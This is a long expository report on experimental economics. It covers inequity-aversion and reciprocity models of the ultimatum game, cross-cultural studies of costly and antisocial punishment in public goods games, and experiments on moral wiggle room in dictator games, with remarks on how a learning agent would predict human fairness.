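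To model a whole population, Fehr and Schmidt assumed that alpha is 0 for 30 percent of people, 0.5 for 30 percent, 1 for 30 percent and 4 for the remaining 10 percent. In that population, 60 percent of responders accept a quarter of the pie, 90 percent accept a third, and everyone accepts four ninths. A selfish proposer who knows this keeps an average of 0.45 of the pie by offering a quarter, 0.60 by offering a third and 0.56 by offering four ninths, and so offers a third. Fehr and Schmidt also assumed that beta is 0 for 30 percent of people, 0.25 for 30 percent and 0.6 for 40 percent. By the same arithmetic, proposers with a beta of 0.25 offer four ninths and those with a beta of 0.6 offer half.

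The average offer then comes to 43 percent, close to the 40 percent in Oosterbeek and colleagues' data. The overall refusal rate is much too low, at 3 percent against an observed 16, because only the selfish proposers make offers that anyone refuses, and only one responder in ten refuses them. Real proposers don't know the distribution and have to guess, which probably accounts for some of the difference.

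The formula also implies that the acceptable share does not depend on the stakes, because if the pie grows a hundredfold, the money and the gap between the players both grow a hundredfold. The behavior of Andersen and colleagues' villagers contradicts this. Fehr and Schmidt chose a linear formula for simplicity and admitted that it might not be fully realistic, so the finding is evidence against linearity more than against inequity aversion in general. But a designer who uses the formula in an agent's reward also adopts its linearity.

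### Why the same people accept unfair prices

The best argument for the inequity-aversion model is that it explains when fairness disappears. Roth and colleagues (1991) had nine proposers make simultaneous offers to a single responder, who could accept only the best one. In all four countries studied, the responder was getting almost everything within five or six rounds. Güth, Marchand and Rullière had one proposer offer a share of 50 French francs to several competing responders. By the fifth round, 71 percent of responders were willing to accept an offer of zero, and the average offer had fallen to 15 percent of the total.

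Fehr and Schmidt show that competition need not make people selfish, even when it leads them to accept unequal offers. A lone responder can impose equality by refusing an offer, but if a responder with rivals refuses, another responder accepts and she ends up with less than both that responder and the proposer. Since she can't prevent inequality, she does better to take the money even if she hates unequal outcomes.

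They also suggested a variant that would test this, in which the winning proposer can cancel the deal after the responder has accepted the offer. An altruistic proposer would never cancel, because that would hurt the responder, and a selfish one wouldn't either. A strongly inequity-averse proposer who had offered nearly everything would cancel. The responder might therefore prefer an offer of half to a higher one that could be cancelled.

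An agent that observed people only in competitive markets would see behaviour that self-interest alone explains, and it would have no evidence that the same people act differently one to one.

### The same offer with different alternatives

The Fehr-Schmidt formula considers only the final payoffs, so a responder who refuses $2 out of $10 should refuse it regardless of how the offer came about. Falk, Fehr and Fischbacher (2003) tested this in *On the Nature of Fair Behavior* by giving the proposer only two options. One was always 8 for the proposer and 2 for the responder, and the other changed from game to game.

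| The proposer's other option (proposer, responder) | Responders who refused 8 and 2 |
|---|---|
| 5 and 5 | 44 percent |
| 2 and 8 | 27 percent |
| None | 18 percent |
| 10 and 0 | 9 percent |

The offer and the payoffs are identical in every row, yet the refusal rate varies by a factor of five. People refuse most often when the proposer could have offered an equal split instead, and least often when the alternative would have given the person responding even less.

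This is usually called intention-based reciprocity, the idea that people want to hurt those who mean to hurt them and help those who mean to help them. Dufwenberg and Kirchsteiger formalized it, and they apply it to the ultimatum game in van Damme, Binmore and colleagues (2014), *How Werner Güth's ultimatum game shaped our understanding of social behavior*. A player's utility is her money plus Y × (her kindness to the other player) × (what she believes is the other player's kindness to her), where Y is her taste for reciprocity. Kindness is the amount one player means to give the other, minus the midpoint between the most and the least he could have given. When both kindnesses are negative, their product is positive, so a player gains utility from being unkind to someone she believes is being unkind to her.

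Suppose a proposer offers 2 from a pie of 10. The midpoint is 5, so if the responder thinks he expected her to accept, his kindness is 2 − 5 = −3. Refusing costs him 8, so her kindness in refusing is −8. Refusal is worth 24Y to her and acceptance is worth 2, so she refuses if Y is above 1/12. If she thinks he expected a refusal, then in her view he meant her to get nothing. His kindness is then −5, refusal is worth 40Y, and she refuses if Y is above 1/20. When Y is between those values, either response can be an equilibrium, so even an agent that knew Y, the strength of her motive, would need to know what she thought the proposer expected in order to predict her response.

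The theory fits some of Falk and colleagues' results better than others. When the alternative was 10 and 0, the offer of 2 was above the midpoint of 1 and so counts as kind. Refusals should therefore be rare, and they were. When the alternative was 5 and 5, the offer was 1.5 below the midpoint of 3.5. When it was 2 and 8, the offer was 3 below the midpoint of 5, which should have made people angrier, but they refused less often than when the alternative was 5 and 5. Apparently responders don't blame a proposer for declining to take the small share himself. When the proposer had no choice, his kindness was zero by definition, yet 18 percent of responders refused.

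That last figure is the best defense of inequity aversion, since only the payoffs could have influenced those responders. Fehr and Schmidt agreed from the outset that intentions matter, but they left them out of their model because the available theory of intentions covered only two-player games and could not be applied to markets or groups. The evidence is also disputed. Blount (1995) found that people accepted lower offers from a random device than from a proposer, but whether they treated a neutral third party's offers differently from a proposer's depended on how she collected the responses. Van Damme and colleagues note that some economists attribute such results to a concern for fair procedures and see little reciprocity in them.

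The best-shot game is harder to reconcile with the payoffs-only view. Two players contribute to a shared project one after the other, and only the larger contribution counts. If the first contributes nothing, the second earns most by contributing four units, which gives the first player $3.70 and the second 42 cents. If the second also contributes nothing, both get zero. By the Fehr-Schmidt formula, anyone with an alpha above about 0.22 should choose zero for both, and 70 percent of people in Fehr and Schmidt's population have an alpha of 0.5 or more. Yet Prasnikar and Roth (1992) found that play converged on the unequal outcome, even when both players knew all the payoffs.

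Falk attributes this to intentions, and the payoffs make that plausible. A first player who contributes anything ends up with the small share, so contributing nothing is hardly an insult. Another possible reason, suggested by Güth, is that the best-shot game has no outcome that is both equal and efficient for people to hold out for.

### Refusals that make inequality worse

*The private rejection of unfair offers and emotional commitment* (Yamagishi et al., 2009) examines responders in the impunity game. If a responder refuses $2 out of $10, she gets nothing and the proposer still keeps $8. In the inequity-aversion model, accepting gives her a utility of 2 − 6α and refusing gives her −8α, where α measures how much she dislikes being behind. Accepting is better by 2 + 2α, so a larger α gives her more reason to accept.

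Between 30 and 40 percent of responders still refused unfair offers. The refusal rate stayed about the same in a private version where the proposer never learned that the responder could refuse, so a wish to tell the proposer what they thought of him does not seem to explain the refusals. Reciprocity does not explain them either, because refusing does the proposer no harm. Yamagishi and colleagues suggest that anger works as a commitment. People who reliably refuse to be treated badly, even at an immediate loss, gain a reputation that benefits them in ordinary life, and on this account the disposition persists in the laboratory.

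In the ordinary ultimatum game, 60 to 70 percent refused similar offers, roughly twice the rate found when refusing could not equalize payoffs. A defender of inequity aversion can cite this difference as evidence that many people care about equalizing payoffs. But removing the power to equalize payoffs also removed the power to retaliate, and this comparison cannot separate their effects.

### What counts as equal

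Inequity aversion needs a reference point for what counts as equitable, and Fehr and Schmidt use the equal split. They justify this for laboratory games by arguing that strangers arrive as equals and get their roles at random. The reference point changes when people earn their roles. Güth and Kocher describe an experiment that auctioned the roles of proposer and responder. Players paid about twice as much to be the proposer, and hardly anyone then split equally. Offers clustered around a third of the total, in line with the prices. Fehr and Schmidt can accommodate this result, since they call the right reference point an empirical question, but their model then predicts nothing until someone finds that reference point.

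The standard also has to be easy to see. The 1982 paper included a second game, in which the proposer sorted five black chips and nine white ones into two piles and the responder chose which pile to keep, leaving the other to the proposer. Every chip was worth 2 to the proposer, while the responder got 2 for a black chip and 1 for a white one. A selfish proposer separates the colours, expecting the responder to take the black pile, which gives the responder 10 and the proposer 18. If the responder takes the white pile, she gets 9 and the proposer gets 10. She gives up only 1 to reduce his payoff by 8, which is a small sacrifice by the standards of the ultimatum game. Under the Fehr-Schmidt formula, any responder with an alpha above 1/7 should do it.

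Yet the selfish prediction was much more accurate in this game than in the ultimatum game. Van Damme's explanation is that people have to do some calculation to notice that the split is unfair, whereas they immediately see an offer of 1 out of 10 as insulting. The formula assumes that people notice every inequality, and a program applying it would detect them all.

Güth dismisses these models as products of a "neoclassical repairshop", in which economists keep assuming that people maximize utility and add a new term to the utility function whenever an experiment contradicts the model. Van Damme prefers gradual repair to having no model. Bolton and Ockenfels, who built a rival model of the same kind, answer that such models now predict a good deal of behaviour inside and outside the laboratory.

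### How Fehr and Schmidt chose their numbers

In *Experimental Economics: Where Next?*, Binmore and Shaked (2010) objected mainly to the values used in the formula. Ultimatum games don't determine these values precisely. A responder who refuses 20 percent and accepts 30 could have any alpha from one third to three quarters. Beta is even harder to estimate, because a proposer who offers half may have a beta above 0.5 or may fear a refusal. Binmore and Shaked argued that a researcher can therefore pick values that suit the other games he wants to explain, in which case the fit does not test the theory. The nine-proposer market does not narrow the range, because the formula gives the same outcome there for every alpha and beta, including zero.

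Fehr and Schmidt replied that they had never offered the values as estimates. They said they had chosen a distribution roughly consistent with ultimatum play to show that a single population could behave fairly in one game and selfishly in another, which many economists had thought impossible. That is a reasonable defence of the 1999 paper as a demonstration, but anyone who builds simulated people from the 30, 30, 30 and 10 percent shares is relying on illustrative figures rather than measurements.

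To settle such a dispute, researchers can measure alpha and beta in some games and use them to predict the same people's choices in others. Blanco, Engelmann and Normann (2011) did this in *A within-subject analysis of other-regarding preferences*. They calculated each person's alpha from the lowest ultimatum offer he or she would accept. For beta they used a modified dictator game, in which people chose between keeping everything and various equal splits. Someone who values 12 each as much as 20 for herself and nothing for the other player has a beta of 0.4. The same people also played a public goods game and a prisoner's dilemma in which one player moved first.

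The model predicted the group's overall behaviour in the other games fairly well, but it did much worse at predicting what individuals would do. Alpha and beta were almost uncorrelated, and a sizeable minority had a beta larger than their alpha, which Fehr and Schmidt's assumptions rule out. Blanco and colleagues concluded that inequity aversion captures different motives in different games, and that people with one of these motives often lack the others.

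Noise partly explains the model's failure at the individual level. A single choice is only a rough measure of a person's alpha, which weakens any correlation. Fehr and Schmidt also built the model to explain the pattern of outcomes across a population, and it does that well. An agent that makes one offer to a stranger needs only the population's rejection curve, so the individual-level failure matters little in that case. It matters more if the agent sees someone refuse a low offer and infers that the same person will share generously when she is ahead.

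## Costly punishment experiments within and across societies

Rejection curves and punishment patterns in public goods games measured in one place may predict behavior very poorly in another. Early experiments, mostly with students in a few rich countries, suggested that people punish free-riders, who then contribute more. In other countries, many people also punish those who contribute the most.

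### Punishment in Zurich

In 1996 Fehr and Gächter had 112 students in Zurich play ten rounds of a public goods game with a punishment stage and ten without. Some students stayed in the same group of four, and the others changed groups every round. Self-interest alone predicts no contributions in any of these conditions.

| Average contribution, out of 20 tokens | Without punishment | With punishment |
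|---|---|---|
| Changing groups, all rounds | 3.7 | 11.5 |
| Changing groups, last round | 1.9 | 12.3 |
| Fixed groups, all rounds | 7.5 | 17.0 |
| Fixed groups, last round | 3.2 | 18.2 |

Contributions jumped as soon as the researchers introduced the punishment stage and dropped as soon as they removed it. The students evidently expected their partners to punish free-riding even before they had seen anyone do it.

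In fixed groups, a student who contributed at least 14 tokens less than the others' average received 6.8 punishment points, which took away about two thirds of that round's income. Students who received points after contributing less than the full 20 tokens contributed more in the next round 89 percent of the time in fixed groups and 78 percent of the time in changing groups.

When group membership changes, a free-rider who contributes more after being punished mostly benefits strangers to the person who paid for the punishment. Fehr and Gächter (2002) therefore called it altruistic punishment. In *Homo homini lupus?*, Sylwester, Herrmann and Bryson (2013) point out that this name describes the effect on others rather than the motive, which seems to be anger at cheats.

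Punishment also uses up money. In the early rounds, groups earned less with the punishment stage than without it. Fixed groups earned more with it from the fourth round on, and changing groups did so only in the last two rounds.

Students gave a few punishment points to others who had contributed more than the average. In a footnote, Fehr and Gächter listed possible reasons taken from a questionnaire. Some punishers might have made mistakes, wanted to finish ahead of the others, or wanted revenge on the people they assumed were punishing them.

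### The same game in 16 cities

The behavior that seemed a minor oddity in Zurich was common elsewhere. Herrmann and colleagues recruited 1,120 undergraduates of similar age and social class in 16 cities. Fixed groups of four played ten rounds with punishment and ten without. Players never learned who had punished them.

The researchers measured antisocial punishment by how many tokens students spent punishing people who had contributed at least as much as themselves. The table lists the cities from least to most antisocial punishment.

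| City | Average contribution without punishment | With punishment | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boston | 9.3 | 18.0 | +8.7 |
| Melbourne | 4.9 | 14.1 | +9.2 |
| Nottingham | 6.9 | 15.0 | +8.1 |
| St. Gallen | 10.1 | 16.7 | +6.6 |
| Chengdu | 8.0 | 13.9 | +5.9 |
| Zurich | 9.3 | 16.2 | +6.9 |
| Bonn | 9.2 | 14.5 | +5.3 |
| Copenhagen | 11.5 | 17.7 | +6.2 |
| Dnipropetrovsk | 10.6 | 10.9 | +0.3 |
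| Seoul | 7.9 | 14.7 | +6.8 |
| Istanbul | 5.4 | 7.1 | +1.7 |
| Minsk | 10.5 | 12.9 | +2.4 |
| Samara | 9.7 | 11.7 | +2.0 |
| Riyadh | 7.6 | 6.9 | −0.7 |
| Athens | 6.4 | 5.7 | −0.7 |
| Muscat | 10.0 | 9.9 | −0.1 |

Without punishment, students in Muscat contributed slightly more than students in Boston. With punishment, contributions nearly doubled in Boston but did not change in Muscat. An agent that had only watched people play without punishment could not have predicted this. Punishment raised contributions in 11 of the 16 cities, though the evidence was weak in some of those, and made no significant difference in the other five.

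The cities differed only slightly in how heavily students punished free-riders, but much more in antisocial punishment, which in some cities was as harsh as the punishment of free-riders. Cities with more antisocial punishment had lower contributions when punishment was possible, with a rank correlation of −0.90.

Antisocial punishment also seems to weaken the effect of punishing free-riders. Where it was common, low contributors who were punished raised their contributions by less, or not at all. Herrmann and colleagues suggest that free-riders have less reason to contribute more if contributors get punished too, and that people in some places may feel less ashamed of being punished.

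To explain the differences between cities, the researchers used two national measures. One was the strength of civic norms, based on how strongly survey respondents condemned tax evasion, benefit fraud and fare dodging. The other was a rule-of-law index covering the courts, the police and contract enforcement. Students from countries with stronger civic norms punished free-riders more and contributors less. A stronger rule of law was also associated with less antisocial punishment, but had no clear link to the punishment of free-riders.

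These links are only correlations, and they cover 15 countries because two of the 16 cities are Swiss. Sylwester and colleagues note that antisocial punishment was also more common in poorer, less democratic and less individualistic countries, and that it is hard to tell which of these factors matters most. Causation could also run the other way, if people who punish contributors make it harder to build fair institutions.

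Later studies reviewed by Sylwester and colleagues found similar differences between countries. American and Romanian students cooperated about equally without punishment, but the Romanians often punished contributors once they could. In a comparison of Russia and Switzerland, people played only once with each group. The Russians punished contributors more, and the opportunity to punish reduced cooperation in Russia, mainly because the highest contributors cut back. People in both countries accurately predicted the local level of antisocial punishment. They seem to have understood their neighbours well, and an agent trained on data from another country would lack that understanding.

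Results also depend on the form of the game. In Herrmann and colleagues' experiment, students in Chengdu behaved much like students in Boston. But in a two-player game where each player could cooperate, defect or punish in every round, punishment increased cooperation in Boston and not in Beijing, where players punished much more indiscriminately.

### Why people punish contributors

Since a dislike of inequality gives people little reason to punish contributors, revenge is a more plausible motive. Punished free-riders cannot see who punished them, but they can guess that the high contributors did. Herrmann and colleagues found that the more punishment people received in one round, the more antisocial punishment they gave in the next. The effect was clear in seven cities and weak or absent in the others.

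However, revenge for earlier punishment cannot be the whole explanation. Bryson, Mitchell and Powers report in *Understanding and Addressing Cultural Variation in Costly Antisocial Punishment* that antisocial punishment occurred in the first round, before anyone had received punishment points. The Russians who played only once with each group also had no earlier punishment from those partners to avenge. Fehr and Gächter suggested that some people may punish first because they expect the contributors to punish them, but that is harder to test.

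Sylwester and colleagues favour competition for status as an explanation for punishment. When a punisher spends one token to take three from the target, the punisher gains two tokens relative to the target. If people punish to get ahead, they should stop when taking one token costs one token, because punishing no longer changes the gap.

Some people seem to use antisocial punishment to get ahead, but others must have another reason. In a Swiss experiment, antisocial punishment disappeared at the higher price. In an experiment by Egas and Riedl with Dutch speakers from around the world, it made up 28 percent of all punishment at the low price and around 20 percent at the higher one. It still made up 13 percent when punishers had to pay three tokens to take one, although they were then falling behind their targets. American free-riders who punished contributors did not respond to the price.

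People may also resent or distrust those who seem too generous. In a different experiment, American participants voted to expel members who gave a lot to the group and took little, as well as selfish members. But if resentment of generosity drove most antisocial punishment, the highest contributors should have received the most of it. In most of the cities Herrmann and colleagues studied, they received less than people who had contributed only a little more than the punisher.

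That pattern fits a more practical motive, pushing others to contribute even more. Bryson and colleagues describe cases in which the lowest contributor punished the second lowest, apparently hoping to free-ride on a larger pot. An experiment by Masclet and colleagues counts against both resentment and this practical motive. Players could send reprimands that cost nobody any money, and they reprimanded free-riders but not high contributors. Someone who resented generosity, or wanted more of it, could have used a free reprimand to say so. Players seem to have punished contributors only when the punishment cost the contributors money.

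People may also treat generous strangers as outsiders. In an experiment in Papua New Guinea, antisocial punishment was most common when the person dividing the money came from a different group from both the recipient and the punisher. Herrmann and colleagues suggest that students in more collectivist countries, where people deal mostly with others in their close networks, may have seen their anonymous partners as outsiders. This could help explain the differences between countries, which revenge alone does not explain.

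Researchers also use evolutionary models to study how such behaviour could survive. Bryson and colleagues describe simulated populations in which agents play one public goods game with punishment in each generation, and those with higher payoffs have more offspring. After a set number of generations, all the groups mix and new ones form, so groups that have grown larger supply more of the next population.

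In Bryson and colleagues' simulations, antisocial punishers never did better than the alternatives unless punishing itself brought a net benefit. The punisher bears the whole cost, while everyone else in the group gains as much from the target's loss as the punisher does. Bryson and colleagues think the missing benefit is status. Their simulations support the claim that something must offset the cost, but they don't show that it is status, because the researchers just added a benefit to the payoffs. By the same logic, agents trained only on their own payoffs would probably learn not to punish contributors unless doing so raised those payoffs.

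### Small-scale societies

All the students in the 16 cities came from complex modern societies. *"Economic man" in cross-cultural perspective* (Henrich, Boyd and colleagues, 2005) describes experiments in 15 small-scale societies of foragers, herders and small farmers. The project grew out of a surprising result in 1996, when the Machiguenga, who farm in the Peruvian Amazon, made much lower offers in the ultimatum game than students anywhere. Twelve field researchers then ran the game elsewhere, with anonymous players and stakes of at least a day's wages.

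| Society | Average offer | All offers refused | Offers of 20 percent or less refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Machiguenga, Peru | 26 percent | 1 of 21 | 1 of 10 |
| Hadza, Tanzania | 33 percent | 13 of 55 | 9 of 21 |
| Tsimane, Bolivia | 37 percent | 0 of 70 | 0 of 5 |
| Gnau, Papua New Guinea | 38 percent | 10 of 25 | 3 of 6 |
| Au, Papua New Guinea | 43 percent | 8 of 30 | 1 of 1 |
| Aché, Paraguay | 48 percent | 0 of 51 | 0 of 2 |

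More than three quarters of Machiguenga offers were below 30 percent, and responders refused only one. Nearly half of the offers to Tsimane responders were 30 percent or less, and the responders accepted every one. An agent trained to expect acceptance would have predicted these responders quite well but been wrong about the proposers, since people did not commonly offer the minimum in any society.

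The samples are small, especially for low offers, and each site had its own researcher. But the researcher who worked with the Machiguenga used the same procedure with students in Los Angeles. The students offered 48 percent on average, compared with 26 percent among the Machiguenga. A difference that large is unlikely to come from the procedure.

Au and Gnau responders refused offers above half about as often as offers below half. Henrich, Boyd and colleagues, in *In Search of Homo Economicus*, relate this to local customs of gift-giving. Accepting a large gift, even an unsolicited one, obliges the recipient to repay it whenever the giver chooses and puts them in a subordinate position. They also relate the Hadza and Aché results to how hunters share meat. Many Hadza hunters share reluctantly, for fear of gossip and exclusion, and Hadza proposers made low offers that responders often refused.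 Aché hunters leave their catch at the edge of camp for others to find and share out, and Aché proposers offered nearly half although no responder refused an offer.

These explanations are plausible, but the researchers came up with them after seeing the results. A more systematic analysis ranked the societies by how much people relied on markets and how much they gained from working together outside the family. The two rankings explained 68 percent of the variation in average offers between societies, while age, sex and relative wealth explained almost none of it.

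A second round of experiments used more uniform methods. Henrich, McElreath and colleagues (2006), in *Costly Punishment Across Human Societies*, studied 1,762 adults in 15 populations. Responders decided in advance which offers they would accept. In every population, they refused less often as offers rose from nothing to half. Overall, 56 percent of responders refused an offer of 10 percent, but this share was below 15 percent in five populations and above 60 percent in four.

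Refusing generous offers was fairly widespread. In six of the 14 non-student populations, refusals rose again as offers increased from half to the whole sum. In two of those populations, about half or more of the responders rejected an offer of the whole sum. The researchers tested everyone's understanding before the game and think confusion is unlikely to explain these refusals.

The same study included a game in which a third person watches one player divide money with another. The observer has half as much money as the amount being divided, and can give up a fifth of it to take three times that amount from the divider. When the divider gave nothing, two thirds of observers paid to punish. More than 90 percent of Gusii and Maragoli observers in Kenya did so, compared with about 28 percent of Tsimane and Hadza observers. Yet the Hadza often refuse low offers made to themselves. An agent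 that learned from these refusals that the Hadza punish unfairness would overestimate how often they punish it on someone else's behalf.

*Markets, Religion, Community Size, and the Evolution of Fairness and Punishment* (Henrich, 2010) examines what explains these differences. It measures market involvement by the share of a household's calories that it buys. Communities that bought 20 percentage points more of their calories tended to make offers about 2 to 3 points higher. Members of a world religion also offered more, but this finding is tentative because few people in the sample belonged to none.

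Larger communities punished more. In Henrich's statistical model, the most common response in a community of 50 people was to accept any offer, and in one of 5,000 it was to reject anything less than half. Henrich argues that gossip and reputation can enforce norms in a small community, while a large one has to rely on punishment. The data fit this explanation but do not establish whether larger communities or more punishment came first.

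### The objection to student samples

Most early experiments used samples that researchers call WEIRD, meaning Western, educated, industrialized, rich and democratic. Critics object that findings from such samples may describe a particular kind of society rather than people in general. Ultimatum experiments in different countries did not resolve this objection, because the players were usually students. Students in Pittsburgh, Ljubljana, Jerusalem, Tokyo and Yogyakarta behaved much alike, and their behaviour looked universal until researchers tried the game with the Machiguenga, who played differently.

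Earlier experiments with fixed groups in the United States and western Europe had always found that punishment increased cooperation. Herrmann and colleagues found the least antisocial punishment in these same places, so economists had been testing the theory that punishment increases cooperation mainly where it works best.

The objection has limits. Punishment worked well in Seoul and Chengdu and badly in Athens, so the boundary is not simply between the West and everywhere else. In the first round of small-scale experiments, American students fell between other groups, refusing offers more often than the Machiguenga or Tsimane but less often than the Hadza, Au or Gnau. In the second round, the rejection curve for offers below half had the same basic shape in every population.

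Herrmann and colleagues' sample also consisted entirely of undergraduates, so it shows how much students differ between countries, but not how older adults would play. People's behaviour in these games keeps changing until their mid-twenties, so students may not represent even their own country. For an agent, the safest conclusion is that rejections become more common as offers fall further below half across populations, but that the rejection rates themselves differ. Antisocial punishment rates generalize even less well, and an agent trained on choices from Boston would have little basis for predicting those in Muscat.

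### The best offer in different societies

In the ultimatum game, these differences can change which offer earns a selfish proposer the most. Henrich, McElreath and colleagues calculated that offer for each population from the refusals they observed. It was 10 percent of the stake in eight of the populations and 50 percent in two.

To see why, write s for the share offered and suppose that everyone accepts half. Offering half then earns the proposer 0.5 of the stake, so it beats a lower offer whenever:

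(chance that people accept s) × (1 − s) < 0.5

Half is the best offer for a selfish proposer only if fewer than 56 percent of people accept a tenth, fewer than 63 percent accept a fifth, fewer than 72 percent accept three tenths, and fewer than 84 percent accept four tenths.

Suppose an agent moves between two societies, one tolerant and one strict. Everyone in both accepts an offer of half, but 85 percent of people in the tolerant society accept an offer of a tenth, compared with 40 percent in the strict one. These two rates are illustrative, but close to the ranges the researchers observed.

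| Offer | Proposer's average earnings, tolerant society | Proposer's average earnings, strict society |
|---|---|---|
| 10 percent | 76.5 percent of the stake | 36 percent of the stake |
| 50 percent | 50 percent of the stake | 50 percent of the stake |

An agent that learned to offer half in the strict society gives up 26.5 points of income in the tolerant one, but no deal fails and the responder gains more than the agent loses. An agent that learned to offer a tenth in the tolerant society loses only 14 points in the strict one, but 60 percent of its deals fail, which leaves both sides worse off.

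If the agent cannot tell which society it is in and must choose between these two offers, it earns more by offering a tenth when it thinks the chance of being in the tolerant society is above about 35 percent. So a selfish agent that understands the rejection curves perfectly may still choose an offer that most people in the strict society refuse.

Human proposers mostly offer more than would maximize their income. In the first round of experiments in small-scale societies, average offers were above the income-maximizing offer in every society where researchers could estimate it, though in about half of those the difference was too uncertain to be sure of. Risk aversion does not explain this generosity well, because directly measured attitudes to risk did not predict offers among the Mapuche of Chile or the Sangu of Tanzania. Proposers may instead have been unsure how often others would refuse,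 and have offered just enough to feel safe. An agent with accurate refusal data would not have that uncertainty, and would offer the Tsimane far less than their neighbours do.

Offering more is not always safer. In populations where refusals rise again as offers go above half, an agent that offers 80 percent to avoid a refusal keeps less of the money and is refused more often than if it had offered half.

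## Experiments in which people avoid being fair

An agent that knows how people in a particular society usually behave can still misjudge them, because many people act less generously when a small change to the game gives them an excuse. Experimenters have made such changes while keeping the sums of money the same or nearly the same. Most of these experiments used versions of the dictator game, so fear of refusal does not explain the results.

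### Choosing not to know

Dana, Weber and Kuang (2007), in *Exploiting moral wiggle room*, let dictators choose between option A, which always paid the dictator $6, and option B, which always paid the dictator $5. The recipient's payment depended on which of two games a coin toss had selected.

| | Conflicting game (dictator, recipient) | Aligned game (dictator, recipient) |
|---|---|---|
| Option A | $6, $1 | $6, $5 |
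| Option B | $5, $5 | $5, $1 |

In one condition, dictators knew that the option that paid them more paid the recipient less, and most gave up a dollar so that the recipient would get four more. In the other, dictators saw only their own payoffs but could click a button to see the recipient's for free. Grossman and Hua (2025), in *Willful Ignorance in Social Decisions*, report that 44 percent of the dictators in this second condition chose without clicking the button.

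Clicking takes a little effort and delays the payment, which may have discouraged some people from doing it. Larson and Capra (2009), in a comment also titled *Exploiting moral wiggle room*, removed this difference by making dictators open one of two folders, only one of which revealed the recipient's payoffs. They also made sure that nobody, including themselves, could trace a choice to the person who made it.

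| Share choosing the fair option in the conflicting game | Dana, Weber and Kuang | Larson and Capra |
|---|---|---|
| Payoffs visible | 74 percent | 78 percent |
| Payoffs hidden, free to reveal | 37 percent | 22 percent |
| Hidden, among dictators who looked | 75 percent | 40 percent |
| Hidden, among dictators who did not look | 0 percent | 0 percent |

Larson and Capra had only 27 dictators, so their percentages are rough, but the drop is too large for chance or the effort of clicking to explain. Dana, Weber and Kuang call the opportunity to act selfishly without being plainly unfair "moral wiggle room". They concluded that many of the fair dictators mainly disliked appearing unfair, to themselves or to others.

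The experimenters also tested two other excuses for selfishness. Marginal Revolution's *Moral Wiggle Room* (2006), an economics blog post, describes a version with two dictators, where the recipient got the low payment only if both chose selfishly. Each dictator became much more likely to choose selfishly. This is weaker evidence of excuse-making than it seems, because the second dictator also gets $6. The Fehr-Schmidt formula averages a player's lead over all the other players, so the recipient's shortfall counts half as much as before, and the formula predicts some of the drop in fair choices.

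In the other version, which Regner (2016) describes, a computer picked an option at random if the dictator took too long. Several dictators let the time run out, although they seem to have had long enough to choose. More dictators than usual chose selfishly.

Later experiments confirm the effect of hidden information, but the average effect is smaller. *Ignorance by Choice* (Vu, Soraperra and colleagues, 2023) pooled 33,603 decisions by 6,531 people. Forty percent avoided information they could easily have had, and altruistic choices were 15.6 percentage points less common than when people had the information. That is less than half the 37-point drop in the original experiment.

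Grossman and Hua found rates of avoidance between 16 and 73 percent in 14 articles that used this game. In one experiment they review, avoidance fell sharply when people had to choose actively whether to see the information, and fell further when it appeared by default.

### Paying to leave unseen

In *What you don't know won't hurt me*, Dana, Cain and Dawes (2006) asked dictators to divide $10 with someone who did not yet know about the game. After each dictator had decided, the researchers offered them the option to take $9 and leave, in which case the recipient would get nothing and never hear of the game.

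Twenty of 61 dictators took the $9, including 17 of the 43 who had planned to give something. This choice is hard to explain by preferences over payoffs, because a selfish dictator does better by keeping all $10, and one who cares about the recipient does better by keeping $9 and giving $1.

The dictators who paid a dollar to leave apparently did so to avoid disappointing the recipient, not to escape a difficult decision or because they took the offer as a hint about what the researchers wanted. Dana, Cain and Dawes tested these explanations with a private version in which the recipient would never learn where any money came from. The decision was just as difficult and the hint just as strong, but only one of 24 dictators left.

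The researchers suggest a simple formula for this motive:

utility = X − m − a × |μ − m|

Here X is the money to be divided, m is the gift, μ is the gift the dictator thinks the recipient expects, and a measures how much she minds falling short of it. Suppose she has $10 and thinks the recipient expects $5. If a is 0.5, giving nothing is worth 10 − 2.5 = 7.5 to her and giving $5 is worth 5, so she gives nothing. If she can leave with $9 instead, the recipient knows nothing and so expects nothing, which makes leaving worth the full 9. She therefore prefers to leave, as does anyone with an a above 0.2.

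Under this formula, everyone who gives only to meet an expectation should pay to leave. But 26 of the 43 people who had planned to give stayed, and in the private version 13 of 24 dictators gave money to someone who expected none. Many people must have had another reason to give, which could well have been concern for the recipient.

### Adding an option to take

In *On the Interpretation of Giving in Dictator Games*, List (2007) gave two players $5 each, then gave one of them, the dictator, another $5 and let her pass on any part of it. Other dictators could also take money from the recipient. In a final condition, both players had first earned their money by sorting mail for half an hour.

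| What the dictator could do | Gave something | Average gift |
|---|---|---|
| Give up to $5 | 71 percent | $1.33 |
| Give up to $5 or take $1 | 35 percent | $0.33 |
| Give up to $5 or take up to $5 | 10 percent | −$2.48 |
| The same, with earned money | 6 percent | −$1.00 |

Bardsley had earlier let dictators give up to seven units or take up to two, and he also found them less willing to give.

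A preference over payoffs could explain some of this. A dictator who gives $1 might prefer taking $1, and switch to it when she can. But that preference gives her no reason to switch to giving nothing, which she could already do. List's averages imply that about a fifth of dictators took the dollar when that was the most they could take. That leaves more than 40 percent who neither gave nor took, compared with 29 percent who gave nothing in the original game. The comparison is uncertain because the original game had only 24 dictators, but it suggests that the option to take changed some people's choices even when they did not use it.

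List argues that people infer what others expect of them from the available options. Keeping everything is the meanest choice in the original game, but it seems fairly decent when the alternative is to take someone's money. The dictators were not simply selfish, since 66 percent of them left the other player's money alone when both players had earned their money, although they could have taken $5.

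### Audiences and the even split

Andreoni and Bernheim (2009), in *Social Image and the 50-50 Norm*, point out that often few gifts are just below half, and that the number of even splits depends on who can observe the choice. If people differed only in how much they value equality, a gift of 45 percent should be about as common as slightly larger or smaller ones.

They explain both patterns by assuming that people care about being thought fair as well as about fairness itself. Economists call this a social-image model. Suppose a dictator with $10 would privately like to give $4.50. Observers know that the fairest people give $5, so $4.50 would mark her as slightly less fair. By giving another 50 cents, she can pass as one of the fairest. If enough people reason this way, gifts just below half disappear and even splits become more common. Someone who would privately like to give $1 would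 have to give another $4 for the same reputation, and may not bother.

The model also predicts that giving will change if the audience cannot tell who is responsible for a small gift. Andreoni and Bernheim tested this in a modified dictator game. Collins explains in *Reputation* that dictators changed their offers depending on whether the recipient would infer that the offer came from them.

### Is fairness a preference over payoffs?

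These experiments support an argument against treating fairness as a fixed taste for certain divisions of money:

1. If fairness were a stable preference over payoffs alone, hiding information that people can easily get, or adding an option they do not use, would not change what they choose.
2. Both changes do affect what people choose.
3. So a preference over payoffs is at most part of the explanation, and the rest may be a concern with image.

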